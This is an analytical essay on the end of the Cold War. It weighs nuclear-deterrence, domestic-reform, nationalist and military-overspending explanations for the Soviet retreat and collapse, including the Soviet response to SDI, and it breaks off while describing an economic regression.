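After 1945 Moscow kept a belt of communist states between itself and the West. Germany had invaded across that territory in 1941, and controlling it gave the Soviet army room to fall back and time to mobilise, though it could not stop missiles. Once the Soviet Union could deter an invasion by threatening nuclear retaliation, the belt was worth much less as a defence, but Moscow still had to pay for the subsidies and garrisons. Deudney and Ikenberry add that nuclear weapons made Soviet expansion too dangerous, so the belt was of little use for attack either. Military parity with the West also made Soviet leaders feel more secure. Gorbachev could therefore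 give up the buffer states and try risky reforms at home without inviting an invasion.

Deudney and Ikenberry also argue that the shared danger of nuclear war gave both superpowers a strong reason to cooperate. This mechanism is separate from the buffer argument, which explains only why retreat was safe. The Soviet Union was safe from a deliberate invasion but could still perish in a war that began by accident or got out of hand, so its leader had a reason to want to retreat as well as the security to do so. In *Soviet reform and the end of the Cold War* (1991), they trace the idea of a common nuclear danger in Gorbachev's speeches. Speeches are weak evidence of motive, though, because a leader who needed to cut military spending for other reasons would have found the same theme useful.

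The nuclear argument also gives reason to doubt that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to give in. Henry Nau, another political scientist, holds that it pushed Moscow into an untenable position. Deudney and Ikenberry reply that Reagan's assertiveness did little to change the real balance, but mattered because it taught both sides how dangerous the rivalry was. They accept that the Soviet system was already in crisis at home, and that the two sides learned this lesson only because of Gorbachev's unusual beliefs and his unexpected agreement with Reagan about nuclear danger. Because so much depended on these two unusual men, the weapons alone cannot explain the outcome.

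Kenneth Oye's essay, which Brooks and Wohlforth cite alongside Deudney and Ikenberry's, extends the argument to the structure of the state. It concerns "morphological and behavioral adaptations to the nuclear peace". A behavioural adaptation is a change of policy, in which leaders cut forces and settle quarrels because doing so has become less risky. A morphological adaptation is a change in the state's political and economic institutions. States that could not mobilise for great-power war had long suffered for it, which favoured governments able to direct money and labour to the army. The Soviet planned economy was an extreme example. If nuclear weapons make such wars very unlikely, a state can more safely adopt looser institutions that serve its consumers better but its army less well.

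This view would explain why reform at home and retreat abroad happened at the same time. But "adaptation" suggests survival, and the Soviet Union did not survive the change. Outside pressure may also have helped hold the old institutions together, in which case removing it did harm as well as good.

Steve Weber argued in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990) that nuclear deterrence had given the superpowers a shared role as "joint custodians" of the international system, and he predicted that their cooperation in the 1990s would go beyond that of the 1970s. It did, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

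### Why the retreat came so late

Brooks and Wohlforth object in a footnote that nothing about nuclear weapons changed appreciably in the 1980s and that the weapons therefore did not propel the new interest in retrenchment.

The margin of safety acknowledged in the same footnote matters more than its place there suggests. Gorbachev needed the acquiescence of a Politburo and a high command full of men who disliked what he was doing, and anything that made retreat less frightening to them gave him more room to act.

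The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when its troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the Prague Spring of 1968. Kramer, in *Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, argues that popular opposition was no deeper in 1989 than in those earlier crises, but Soviet policy had changed. A defender of the nuclear argument can answer that having bombs is different from having a secure second strike. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff in the early 1980s, believed that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union as late as 1963, according to Weber. On this view, the Soviet Union invaded Hungary before its deterrent was secure, and Czechoslovakia when it was close to parity but had not reached it. By 1981, with parity long established, the Politburo was unwilling to send troops into Poland.

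The sequence fits economic decline as well as it fits the view that the arsenal made retreat safe, and the reasons Andropov gave in 1981 were Western sanctions and the state of the country at home. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 does not fit this view at all, because Moscow already had a secure arsenal and still sent an army to keep hold of a neighbour. The arsenal may explain why retreat was possible, but it does not explain why retreat began in 1988.

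### The same decline without nuclear weapons

If neither side had nuclear weapons, a Soviet Union with the same stagnant economy could still have retreated. Britain cut its commitments before 1914 without nuclear protection. But Britain was an island with a powerful navy, and its efforts to improve relations with Germany did not prevent a war between them.

Without nuclear weapons, a Soviet leader would have been in a worse position. His country had long land borders, people who remembered the German invasion of 1941, and a richer alliance facing it. The Western lead in microelectronics, which worried Soviet officers even when they had a nuclear arsenal, would have threatened the country's survival. Cutting 500,000 troops with no matching American cut would have looked reckless. He would also have needed his allies more, because a state that cannot deter a stronger coalition has to build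 its own. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, argues that nuclear weapons have removed the need for a global balance of power.

Without nuclear weapons, Moscow would probably have held on to Eastern Europe for longer, at greater cost. It might also have fought to stop its decline, as Austria-Hungary did in 1914. If either guess is right, the arsenal contributed to the loss of the Soviet empire. By protecting the homeland, it made the outer positions less valuable and so easier to give up. That is a very good result for anyone who mainly wants to avoid war, but it should be less comforting to a government that cares about its alliances and rank, because a secure arsenal removes one of the better arguments for paying to keep them.

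Gorbachev may not have needed missiles to feel safe, which weakens this counterfactual. Deudney and Ikenberry themselves count the growing number of non-aggressive states around the Soviet Union as a separate source of its security. If he believed that NATO would never attack, he might have retreated even without an arsenal.

### Germany and Lithuania in 1990

German unification is the best available test of this view because it put the most valuable part of the Soviet buffer at stake. If nuclear weapons had freed Soviet leaders from fear of invasion, we would expect them to have treated Germany's choice of alliance as a matter of prestige or money.

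Soviet leaders often talked as though German membership of NATO were a matter of defence. Early in 1990 Gorbachev told his advisers that no one should count on a united Germany joining NATO, according to a record published by the Wilson Center. In February he told Baker that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, as Baker reported in a letter quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NATO Expansion*. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide, recorded in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1990* that Gorbachev declared at a Politburo meeting in early May that Germany must be kept out of NATO "and that's that".

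On 16 May the Politburo approved instructions for talks with Baker, which appear in the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990). Soviet negotiators were to tell Baker that a united Germany in NATO would destroy the balance of power in Europe and create "a dangerous military-strategic situation" for the Soviet Union. The instructions proposed limiting the size of the German army and keeping the four wartime victors' troops in Germany during a transition. Both measures address a conventional threat. The signatories included the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the reformer Alexander Yakovlev, as well as the heads of the army and the KGB.

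This counts against the strong version of the nuclear argument, but not decisively, because the May document was a set of lines to use on an American negotiator, and its drafters had good reason to make the concession sound like a major sacrifice. Chernyaev, writing privately to Gorbachev, called the alarm about NATO approaching Soviet borders nonsense "on the level of 1945". That is close to what Deudney and Ikenberry would expect an adviser to think, but he did not mention nuclear weapons in his account of the memo. He argued that Germany would end up in NATO whatever Moscow did, so Gorbachev should name his conditions while he still could. In an earlier entry, he had worried about something nuclear weapons could not protect, the Soviet victory in the Second World War. He feared that German unification and the loss of allies would take it away, and described it as the country's only recognised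 contribution to human progress.

Both means of pressure that Gorbachev mentioned were non-nuclear. He relied on the Soviet troops in East Germany when speaking with his advisers, and he told the Politburo he would risk breaking off the Vienna talks on conventional forces. He had no credible way to use his warheads to stop Germans from choosing an alliance.

On 31 May, two weeks after the Politburo approved those instructions, Gorbachev accepted that the Germans could choose their alliance. The arsenal had not changed in those two weeks, so it cannot explain why he changed his mind, though it may explain why he could survive doing so. The National Security Archive notes that the settlement and the troop withdrawals stirred up opposition in the army and the party. Van Evera writes in *Primed for Peace* that, by the end of the year, Soviet forces were due to leave Germany by 1994 and the rest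 of Eastern Europe by 1995. Yet the hardliners did not try to seize power in response to the German settlement, but waited until August 1991, when Gorbachev was about to sign a treaty that loosened the Union itself.

Gorbachev's conduct shows the same difference. In the spring of 1990, while losing the argument over Germany, he was blockading Lithuania to make it withdraw its declaration of independence. A state that could deter any invader did not need Lithuania for its defence any more than it needed East Germany. If fear of invasion had decided what Moscow kept, Lithuania should have been fairly easy to let go. Chernyaev thought Gorbachev had no policy there beyond refusing to let the empire break up. He expected any special status for the Baltic republics to bring demands from the others, and noted that the leader of Kazakhstan was already restless. On 5 May he wrote that Moscow should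 let every republic leave, so that those that wished to could come back. Otherwise he expected collapse and bloodshed.

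## The view that domestic reform and nationalism ended the Soviet state

When Chernyaev expected collapse and bloodshed in May 1990, he was worrying about the republics. Many historians and political scientists think he was right to worry about them. They accept that the Soviet economy was doing badly but think a stagnant Soviet Union could have lasted for decades. In their view, it ended when it did because Gorbachev's reforms deprived the central government of its money and authority, and republican leaders and nationalist movements took over both.

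### Why stagnation alone was probably not enough

Soviet output was still growing slowly in 1989. Real incomes then fell by a third in four years, according to the economic historian Mark Harrison (2002) in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*. Between 1928 and 1987 the economy returned to its trend after every shock, and trend growth slowed but never fell to zero. If stagnation had caused the collapse, we would expect the slump to have started before the reforms.

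The population was not close to revolt either. Before Gorbachev, open opposition amounted to a small dissident movement and some emigration. The political scientist Mark Beissinger (2009) notes in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* that secession was a marginal idea even in the Baltic republics. The historian Stephen Kotkin, quoted in American Affairs, called the country in this period "lethargically stable".

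Economic crises also rarely destroy states. In *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?* (2023), Beissinger cites a study of 69 countries between 1900 and 2011. Nearly all had a period of runaway inflation, and almost half had a sovereign debt crisis. Fewer than 7 per cent of cases led to a coup attempt or mass revolt, let alone a break-up.

Russia's survival in the 1990s counts against the view that economic decline ended the Soviet Union. For most of that decade Russian incomes were about two-fifths below their 1989 peak, and insiders kept stripping state property, but the Russian Federation held together. Andrew Barnes (2011), in *Do We Have a Winner?*, uses this comparison to separate the collapse of economic control from the end of the Union. He cites Henry Hale, who attributes the different outcomes to the Soviet Union having one dominant ethnic republic, Russia, that could rival the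 centre. The Russian Federation contained no similar republic.

### How the centre ran out of money

Gorbachev had been in office for six months when Saudi Arabia announced, in September 1985, that it would stop protecting the oil price. Saudi output roughly quadrupled in the next six months and the price collapsed. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's market reforms after 1991, estimates in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007) that this cost Moscow about $20 billion a year. The loss mattered because the Soviet Union needed foreign currency to buy grain. State purchases of domestic grain had stayed at about 65 million tons a year since the 1960s, while the cities had grown by 80 million people. Soviet factories made very little that foreigners wanted, so the country relied on oil exports to pay for imported grain.

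Gaidar lists three ways to cover the loss: charge the Eastern European allies hard currency for their oil, cut food imports, or cut the arms industry. The leadership thought all three too dangerous and borrowed abroad instead. The credit ran out in 1989, when Moscow tried to bring together 300 banks for a large loan and only five agreed. After that it had to ask Western governments, whose loans came with political conditions.

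Gaidar wrote partly to warn Russians against relying on oil again, and Barnes thinks the oil-price explanation of the collapse has become more popular than the evidence warrants. The economy was still providing for its citizens when the price fell, and another leader could have managed with temporary measures. The Saudis had their own quarrel with the other members of the oil cartel, so the price fall is poor evidence that the United States damaged the Soviet economy. The lower price did leave the treasury with little money to spare, and the government's own reforms then made the shortage much worse.

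The most important of these was the Law on State Enterprise, part of the industrial reform of 1987. Managers gained more control over their factories' money and output, but they still could not dismiss workers or set prices that reflected costs, as the Independent Institute notes in a review of Kotkin's work. Under the law, a firm that ran short of money could get cash or a loan guarantee from its ministry. New private cooperatives gave enterprises a way to pay higher wages, and "pocket banks" lent them central-bank money at interest rates below inflation.

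Agriculture cost even more. Barnes reports that subsidies to farms and the food industry exceeded the entire budget deficit in both 1989 and 1990. The state also wrote off about 70 billion roubles of bad farm loans in each of those years. FPRI's *Looking Back Quarter Century USSR's Collapse* (2016) attributes the subsidies to powerful interest groups that Gorbachev struggled to resist.

Because the state still fixed most prices, the extra money produced queues. Harrison reports that, to balance supply and demand, shop prices would have had to rise by 19 per cent in 1985 and by 27 per cent in 1988. The government kept promising to raise prices later, so people hoarded. The economist Anders Åslund focuses on this stage in explaining the collapse. In Deudney and Ikenberry's summary, he argues that state socialism was bound to underperform, but that Gorbachev's shifting and badly designed reforms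 turned a chronic weakness into a crisis.

Harrison himself puts more weight on a wave of strikes. He models the planned economy as a bargain between a dictator and producers. In the simplest version, a producer works hard if

r ≥ e − p

where r is the reward for hard work, e is what the effort costs the producer, and p is the penalty for slacking. If producers stop believing in the penalty, the reward has to cover the whole cost of the effort, so the condition becomes r ≥ e. Harrison thinks that by the 1980s the system depended on a bluff, because enforcing the penalties on a large scale would have cost more than it was worth.

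In the summer of 1989, miners in Ukraine, Siberia and Kazakhstan went on strike despite the threat of punishment, and Gorbachev made concessions instead of punishing them. The state now had to pay for effort it had previously obtained partly through fear, and it had less to pay with. Output began to fall the following year. The timing fits Harrison's model, though so much else went wrong in 1990 that the strikes can hardly account for the whole fall.

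### How the republics took over

When his economic reforms produced disappointing results, Gorbachev decided that conservatives in the party were blocking change. In 1988 he cut back the party's central office, then opened party posts and seats in the legislatures to election. Barnes thinks Gorbachev misread the problem, since managers and ministers were making full use of their new freedoms, often to take state property for themselves.

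According to Deudney and Ikenberry, the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that Gorbachev adopted new policies at home and abroad to build a coalition that could outflank the established elites, but that the groups he tried to mobilise were too weak to overcome them.

The centre had relied mainly on the party to check that people carried out its orders. Gorbachev still had the army, the police and the KGB, which held together almost to the end, but they were not much use for running farms or collecting taxes.

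Meanwhile glasnost, the policy of openness that began in late 1986, had made protest possible. The first huge demonstrations came in February 1988, when up to a million Armenians gathered in Yerevan over Karabakh, a disputed territory in Azerbaijan. Beissinger studied thousands of demonstrations from these years. Those with nationalist but no democratic demands were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic but no nationalist demands, and they drew ten times as many people. Nationalism outdrew economic grievances by an even wider margin, although living standards were falling. These counts are better evidence of what people would march for than of why they had lost patience with Moscow, because someone angry about empty shops could also march for independence.

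Beissinger thinks repression could easily have stopped the nationalist movements in 1988 or early 1989. But in April 1989 the army violently broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital. The backlash ended communist control in Georgia and persuaded many Soviet officials that sending in troops did more harm than good.

The revolutions in Eastern Europe that autumn encouraged the republics further. The Ukrainian movement Rukh carried banners with the message that Poles, Hungarians, East Germans and Czechoslovaks had rejected communist dictatorship and that Ukrainians were next. This partly explains how the retreat from Eastern Europe was connected to the end of the Soviet state, a link that Brooks and Wohlforth left unexplained. If the retreat encouraged the republics to leave, economic decline contributed indirectly to the break-up.

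In 1990 the republics elected their own legislatures. Gorbachev never stood in a popular election for the Soviet presidency, so the republics' leaders could claim a mandate he did not have. In June the Russian legislature declared Russia sovereign by 907 votes to 13. Beissinger writes that the idea had been unimaginable three years earlier. By the end of 1990 every republic had issued a similar declaration.

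Earlier reforms had given the republics the means to act on these declarations. Decrees in 1986 and 1989 handed much of the control over farming to regional authorities, and local leaders started to skip their deliveries to the national food fund. A policy called self-financing let the republics tax and spend for themselves, and so withhold revenue from Moscow. The Russian government also promised lower taxes and lighter regulation to enterprises that recognised its authority rather than the Union's. In March 1991 Chernyaev feared famine in Moscow by June.

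By early 1991 the central government could hardly use force, because Gorbachev needed money from the West, about $100 billion according to Gaidar. When Soviet troops tried to regain control of the Baltic republics that January, Western governments let him know that he could do as he wished but would then not get the money. At this point the rival's wealth did directly affect the break-up, because it gave the West leverage over a nearly bankrupt government.

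Gaidar points out that even if the leaders of the August coup had found troops willing to crush the crowds, they would still have had no grain for the cities. After the coup failed, the Russian government claimed control of the Union ministries on Russian territory. In November the Soviet foreign trade bank told the leadership that the state had no money left. When 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December, Gorbachev had neither the revenue nor the administration to resist.

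### Elite choices or mass movements

Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* that idealism caused the collapse, because Gorbachev believed in "socialism with a human face" and destroyed the system by trying to build it. According to the *Book Review* in Inquiries Journal, Kotkin thinks the elite could have kept the old system going for decades longer. Benjamin Schwarz (2002), reviewing the book, highlights Kotkin's claim that Soviet leaders held back on principle, which kept the collapse from ending in a catastrophic war.

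The historian Vladislav Zubok argues in *Collapse* that Gorbachev's misguided reforms deprived the government of resources and strengthened the separatists. He thinks the Soviet Union might have survived if it had opened up more slowly. *The Fall*, a review of the book in Persuasion, describes Zubok's interest in the "controlled, conservative reforms" that Andropov began in 1983.

Beissinger admires Zubok's archival work but thinks he gives too much weight to economics and to the personalities of Gorbachev and Yeltsin. Zubok suggests that any of several economic plans might have saved the country. Beissinger replies that by 1990 no such plan could have worked until someone had settled whether the Union or the republics were sovereign. Any serious plan would also have required freeing prices and ending subsidies, which would have caused inflation and unemployment. He adds that economics cannot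 explain why the country split along national lines. In his view, by early 1991 the only open questions were when the Union would break up and how far.

Beissinger is more convincing than Kotkin and Zubok on 1990 and 1991. But he also judges that repression would have worked in 1988, which supports their view of the earlier years, when much more still depended on the decisions of a few people in Moscow.

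According to Deudney and Ikenberry, Robert English traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to Western liberal and arms-control thought, which reached Gorbachev's circle through contacts across borders. If English is right, the West helped change the Soviet Union, partly by persuading some of its officials.

### Whether decline produced the reformers

Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the new ideas were a product of decline. They argue that Soviet leaders had little reason to take up Western thinking while the old policies seemed to work, but gained a strong reason when those policies became too expensive.

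Barnes points out that Gorbachev had formed his main beliefs long before Reagan announced his missile-defence programme, before oil income fell and before foreign debt became significant. That chronology is a good argument against the claim that Reagan or the Saudis forced him to reform, but a weak one against Brooks and Wohlforth, because the slowdown they emphasise began in the 1960s, when Gorbachev was still a provincial official.

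Their reply is weaker on why Gorbachev chose remedies that, as Kramer objected, his predecessors would never have considered. Barnes lists other men of Gorbachev's generation who might have become leader, including Boris Pugo, who joined the August coup, and doubts that they would have followed the same path. *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003) argues that neither decline nor ideas can explain why Gorbachev preferred radical change to conventional reform. It attributes his choice to status, since the Soviet Union could hope to remain great while it retreated if it promoted principles for a new world order. Economic decline gave Gorbachev a good reason to want a cheaper foreign policy, but it did not require him to allow elections in Lithuania.

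Richard Ned Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, complains that scholars who explain international politics by power accounted for the Soviet retreat only after it had happened. That criticism applies less easily to the sociologist Randall Collins, because the publisher's description of his book *Macrohistory* dates his prediction of the Soviet empire's breakdown to the early 1980s.

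Collins combines the external and domestic accounts. He argues that rivalry abroad forces a state to spend heavily on its military, which contributes to a fiscal crisis. The elite then splits over what to do, which gives popular movements an opportunity. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, he adds that the crisis is not a matter of ideology, because whoever takes over the government inherits the same problem.

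The order of events fits Collins's theory well, but the sources of the deficit fit it less well, because farm and food subsidies alone were larger than the deficit. But a government able to halve its defence burden could have covered most of the 1989 deficit. Many Soviet cities depended on arms factories, and Gaidar says the leadership never seriously considered deep cuts in 1985 for that reason. The rivalry with the United States had therefore used up much of the money that could have softened the crisis, even if domestic policy triggered it.

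Nick Bisley (2001) argues in *Historical sociology and great power vulnerability* that hostility to the West had become a central part of Soviet state power. If so, ending the confrontation weakened the state at home, even if its nuclear arsenal made it safe to retreat abroad.

### A Soviet Union without reform in 2000

Harrison collects several specialists' guesses about what would have happened without Gorbachev. Vladimir Kontorovich thought that if Andropov had lived longer, the Soviet system "might still be with us". Alexander Dallin expected it to have "hobbled along". Archie Brown claimed only that neither the timing of the end nor the manner of the change was inevitable.

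If Soviet output was 52 per cent of American output in 1985 and then grew one percentage point a year more slowly than American output, it would have been about 45 per cent by 2000. If the Soviet economy had instead stopped growing while the American economy grew by 3 per cent a year, it would have been about a third the size of the American economy by then. Either outcome would have been humiliating for a self-declared superpower, but many states have survived with economies much smaller than that relative to America's.

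Money would have been the more urgent problem, because oil prices did not recover until about 2000. An unreformed leadership would have had to choose among the options that Gaidar lists. It would probably have charged its allies more for oil and let some of them leave the Soviet bloc, as the Politburo had seemed ready to do with Poland in 1981. It might also have rationed food. Gaidar thinks the system would not have survived a month of wartime rations, but that seems too pessimistic. The government would still have had its censors and police, and Andropov's 1983 campaign for workplace discipline had raised effort for a few years.

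The most likely result is a poor and isolated communist state with fewer allies, thousands of warheads and all fifteen republics, though nobody can be very confident about this. Harrison's model implies that the cost of keeping control was rising, so workers might have defied the state's empty threats in 1995 instead of 1989. A later leader might also have tried Gorbachev's reforms from a weaker position. Jeremi Suri writes in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (2002) that the collapse was not inevitable but that a major change in great-power politics was almost unavoidable.

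If this guess is roughly right, American economic superiority explains some Soviet losses better than others. Even without Gorbachev, Moscow would probably have lost some of its allies and its rank to a richer rival, only more slowly. American wealth contributed to the break-up of the state mainly because Gorbachev responded to decline in a way that few of his colleagues would have chosen. Calling the break-up in December 1991 a defeat by the United States credits Washington with an outcome that Bush had tried to prevent.

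## The view that Soviet leaders distrusted their deterrent and overspent

The accounts so far assume that the Soviet Union could have retaliated after any attack. Several American political scientists think Soviet leaders were much less sure of this than most outsiders were. In their view, the United States used its wealth and technology to weaken the Soviet deterrent, and Moscow had to keep spending to restore it.

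### American tracking and Soviet worry

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Against the Soviet Union, the hard part was finding submarines and mobile missiles. The US Navy laid lines of microphones on the seabed and sent its own quieter submarines to follow Soviet ones, but most analysts doubted that such intelligence could ever support a first strike. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that this consensus was seriously overstated. They find that the United States had important successes tracking both submarines and mobile missiles, during the Cold War and after it. A review for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, quotes their main claim that this intelligence was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed".

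The US Navy planned to use its intelligence about the Soviet navy. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how American ships exercised aggressively in seas near the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. A conventional war at sea could therefore have reduced the Soviet nuclear reserve before anyone fired a nuclear weapon. The Soviet navy kept many of its missile submarines close to home and used other ships to guard them, so part of its apparently conventional fleet served to protect the deterrent.

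There is good evidence that Soviet officials worried. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* records that American missile deployments convinced the Soviet high command that the missile fields were "first-strike weapons". Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) adds that Moscow saw the American programmes of the early 1980s as a coordinated effort to change the nuclear balance. The new missiles in Europe, which contributed to the war scare of 1983, could in theory hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Soviet designers planned for Moscow's missile defence system to intercept up to 35 of them.

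Green and Long went further in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), arguing that Soviet leaders doubted they could keep a secure second strike in the long run. Green then challenged the nuclear revolution thesis as a whole in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* describes the puzzle behind the book, which is why the superpowers, and especially the United States, competed so hard between 1969 and 1979 if competition is pointless once both sides have large nuclear forces. Green answers that leaders did not trust the stalemate to last. Lieber and Press made a similar case in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), arguing that a stalemate is harder to create than the thesis assumes and that technology can undo it.

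Lieber and Press (2017) argue that rapid change in counterforce technology makes states less certain of what their adversaries will be able to do, so they need several kinds of retaliatory force as a hedge. A state that reasons this way could spend heavily even while its arsenal is secure. Missiles take years to develop, so a Soviet planner in 1980 had to guess how well the Americans would be able to find Soviet submarines in 1990.

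### Whether doubt was enough to deter

Leitenberg (2026) gives the traditional reply in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, a text from the Cold War. Cities and factories do not move, so the number of weapons needed to devastate a country stays roughly constant. Both superpowers had long since built so many that no plausible losses would leave them with too few. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of the 10,271 Soviet warheads in the treaty count would still have left about 100, more than the 80 or so that Soviet planners relied on.

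The surviving weapons would have been useless if the attack had also cut off the missile crews from their leaders, but an American president could not have counted on that. Deterrence only required him to doubt that a first strike would succeed, and nothing in Long and Green's account of submarine tracking suggests that any president stopped doubting it.

This reply is convincing about American behaviour but explains much less about how Soviet leaders felt, because an arsenal can be an effective deterrent and still leave its owners anxious. Suppose a surprise attack had a 5 per cent chance of disarming the Soviet Union. The 95 per cent chance of disaster would deter a prudent attacker, but the defender would still face a one in twenty chance of losing everything if the attacker were reckless, and may well think it worth spending a great deal of money to reduce that risk.

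According to the National Security Archive interviews, a Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 concluded that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and the high command thought it had to avoid using nuclear weapons whatever the consequences.

The distrust was probably real in 1983 but had stopped driving policy well before 1991. The START negotiations offer some evidence of this. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union, and that the 1991 treaty was a triumph for Washington's version of that idea over Moscow's. If Soviet leaders had seriously feared a disarming strike, they should have resisted hardest here, but they signed. Belousov's willingness to accept a two-to-one disadvantage suggests that lack of money was part of the reason, but a government that expected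 an attack would have cut other spending first.

### Forced or chosen

The overspending view also requires that the fear caused the spending. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense* (1981), the RAND economist Abraham Becker asked why the Soviet military budget had grown steadily for two decades while the economy slowed. He doubted that foreign threats explained much of the growth. He thought it reflected Soviet leaders' priorities, which the people and institutions making the decisions kept in place.

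Becker wrote without access to Soviet archives, but the records that Podvig later studied support him. The defence industry drew up its own proposals and normally ignored whether a weapon would make the nuclear balance less stable. Its most reliable argument was that the Soviet Union needed whatever the Americans had. In November 1984 the United States tested an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft, and two weeks later the Soviet leadership approved a similar weapon. American technology shaped Soviet weapons choices in such cases, but nobody had to show that it endangered the Soviet deterrent.

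American institutions may have worked in much the same way. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, Scott Sagan wanted more emphasis on bureaucratic forces, and Jayita Sarkar wanted more on the defence industry's role in shaping the American arsenal.

In the 1970s many Americans had a more alarming explanation for the spending than Green and Long's, attributing it to ambition rather than something closer to fear. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the influence of Team B, a panel formed in 1976 to reassess the intelligence on Soviet strategic forces. American estimates came to include the view that Moscow rejected mutual deterrence and intended to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". The Soviet government denied seeking military advantage.

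The make-up of the arsenal is a partial test. A state that mainly feared losing its weapons in a first strike would put as many as possible where an enemy could not find them. By the treaty count of September 1990, submarines carried 2,804 Soviet warheads and mobile land missiles 618, which together come to a third of the total. Most of the rest sat in silos whose positions the Americans knew, or on bombers at airfields. The Soviet Union was moving towards mobile missiles, but slowly. That looks more like an industry that went on building what it was good at than like a leadership in fear of a disarming strike. (A defender of the distrust view could answer that silos are useful if the missiles leave them before the enemy's warheads arrive, although a country that depends on that has another reason to be nervous.)

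Distrust of the deterrent explains spending on nuclear forces, but it does not explain tank armies in East Germany or the war in Afghanistan well. Conventional forces almost certainly took the larger share of the military budget, since they included the great majority of the troops and most of the tanks, aircraft and ships. An exact split is harder to give, partly because some forces, such as the ships that guarded missile submarines, served both nuclear and conventional purposes. Podvig also warns that cost estimates for Soviet military programmes are very unreliable, and that the official figures may not be comparable between programmes or periods.

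Even on a generous estimate, nuclear forces accounted for a minority of Soviet defence spending. If defence took 15 per cent of output and nuclear forces took between a fifth and a third of that, they cost 3 to 5 per cent of output. To reduce total spending to the level of a much less militarised country, Moscow had to cut its conventional forces, which existed largely to hold Eastern Europe and match NATO. It had chosen these commitments, though by the 1980s they were hard to abandon.

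### Reagan's missile defence programme

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons, some of them in orbit, that would destroy missiles in flight. It is the expensive American project most often said to have forced the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he always felt it had played some role in the Soviet Union's end.

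Even a missile shield too leaky to stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, so Soviet leaders at first saw SDI as an attempt to deny them the ability to retaliate. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences.

Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response to the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. At first, neither the political leaders nor the military grasped the scale of the programme. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry was more enthusiastic, because it could use SDI to argue for projects it already wanted.

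In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, D-20 on ground-based missile defences and SK-1000 on space. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered defence, but did not commit to deploying one. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The industry had included the Mir space station and the Soviet space shuttle in SK-1000, probably to make their funding more secure.

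One of the showpieces was Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites. Engineers rushed to prepare a test craft, although they still had no laser suitable for space. By the time the craft was ready, Gorbachev was trying to restrict weapons in orbit, and officials had cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The craft took off on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

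By then the Soviet Union had found a cheaper response. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, where Reagan had refused to limit SDI, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defence instead of copying it. Engineers proposed missiles with shorter burn times, rotating bodies that a laser would heat less, and better decoys. One design gave a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight. A companion programme aimed to shoot down the American satellites. Most of this used proven technology.

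By Soviet estimates, the anti-satellite programme cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000, although SK-1000 also included a space station and a shuttle. In 1987 the leadership approved the countermeasures and effectively dropped its demand for limits on SDI. It never deployed the missile countermeasures, because they were a contingency plan for a defence that the United States did not build.

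Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the response to it, substantially raised the Soviet military burden. Because the cost data are so poor, he judges the size of the programmes mainly by flight tests and deployed hardware. He could therefore have missed spending on research that produced neither. But American estimates show no surge. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that Soviet military spending grew by 3 per cent after inflation in 1988, about the usual rate.

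SDI may still have frightened Gorbachev. When he told the Politburo on 4 October 1986 that the country would lose another round of the arms race, there was not yet a programme of cheap countermeasures, and his own defence industry was pressing for an expensive one. He had reason to fear a large expense, though the Soviet Union never had to bear it. The outcome supports the view that nuclear weapons can protect a state against a richer rival, because the United States began a costly project to blunt the Soviet deterrent and Soviet engineers worked out how to preserve it for much less.

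### How much military competition slowed growth

SDI was a small part of the military burden, so the burden as a whole might still have ruined the economy. The economists Easterly and Fischer made the best-known attempt to measure this. The World Bank's *The Soviet Economic Decline Dataset* contains their annual figures for the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1987 and for its republics from 1970 to 1990.

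They began by comparing countries. Their method, which Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, summarises, was a regression, a way of estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In simplified form:

growth = constant + effects of (starting income, population growth, schooling, investment) + residual

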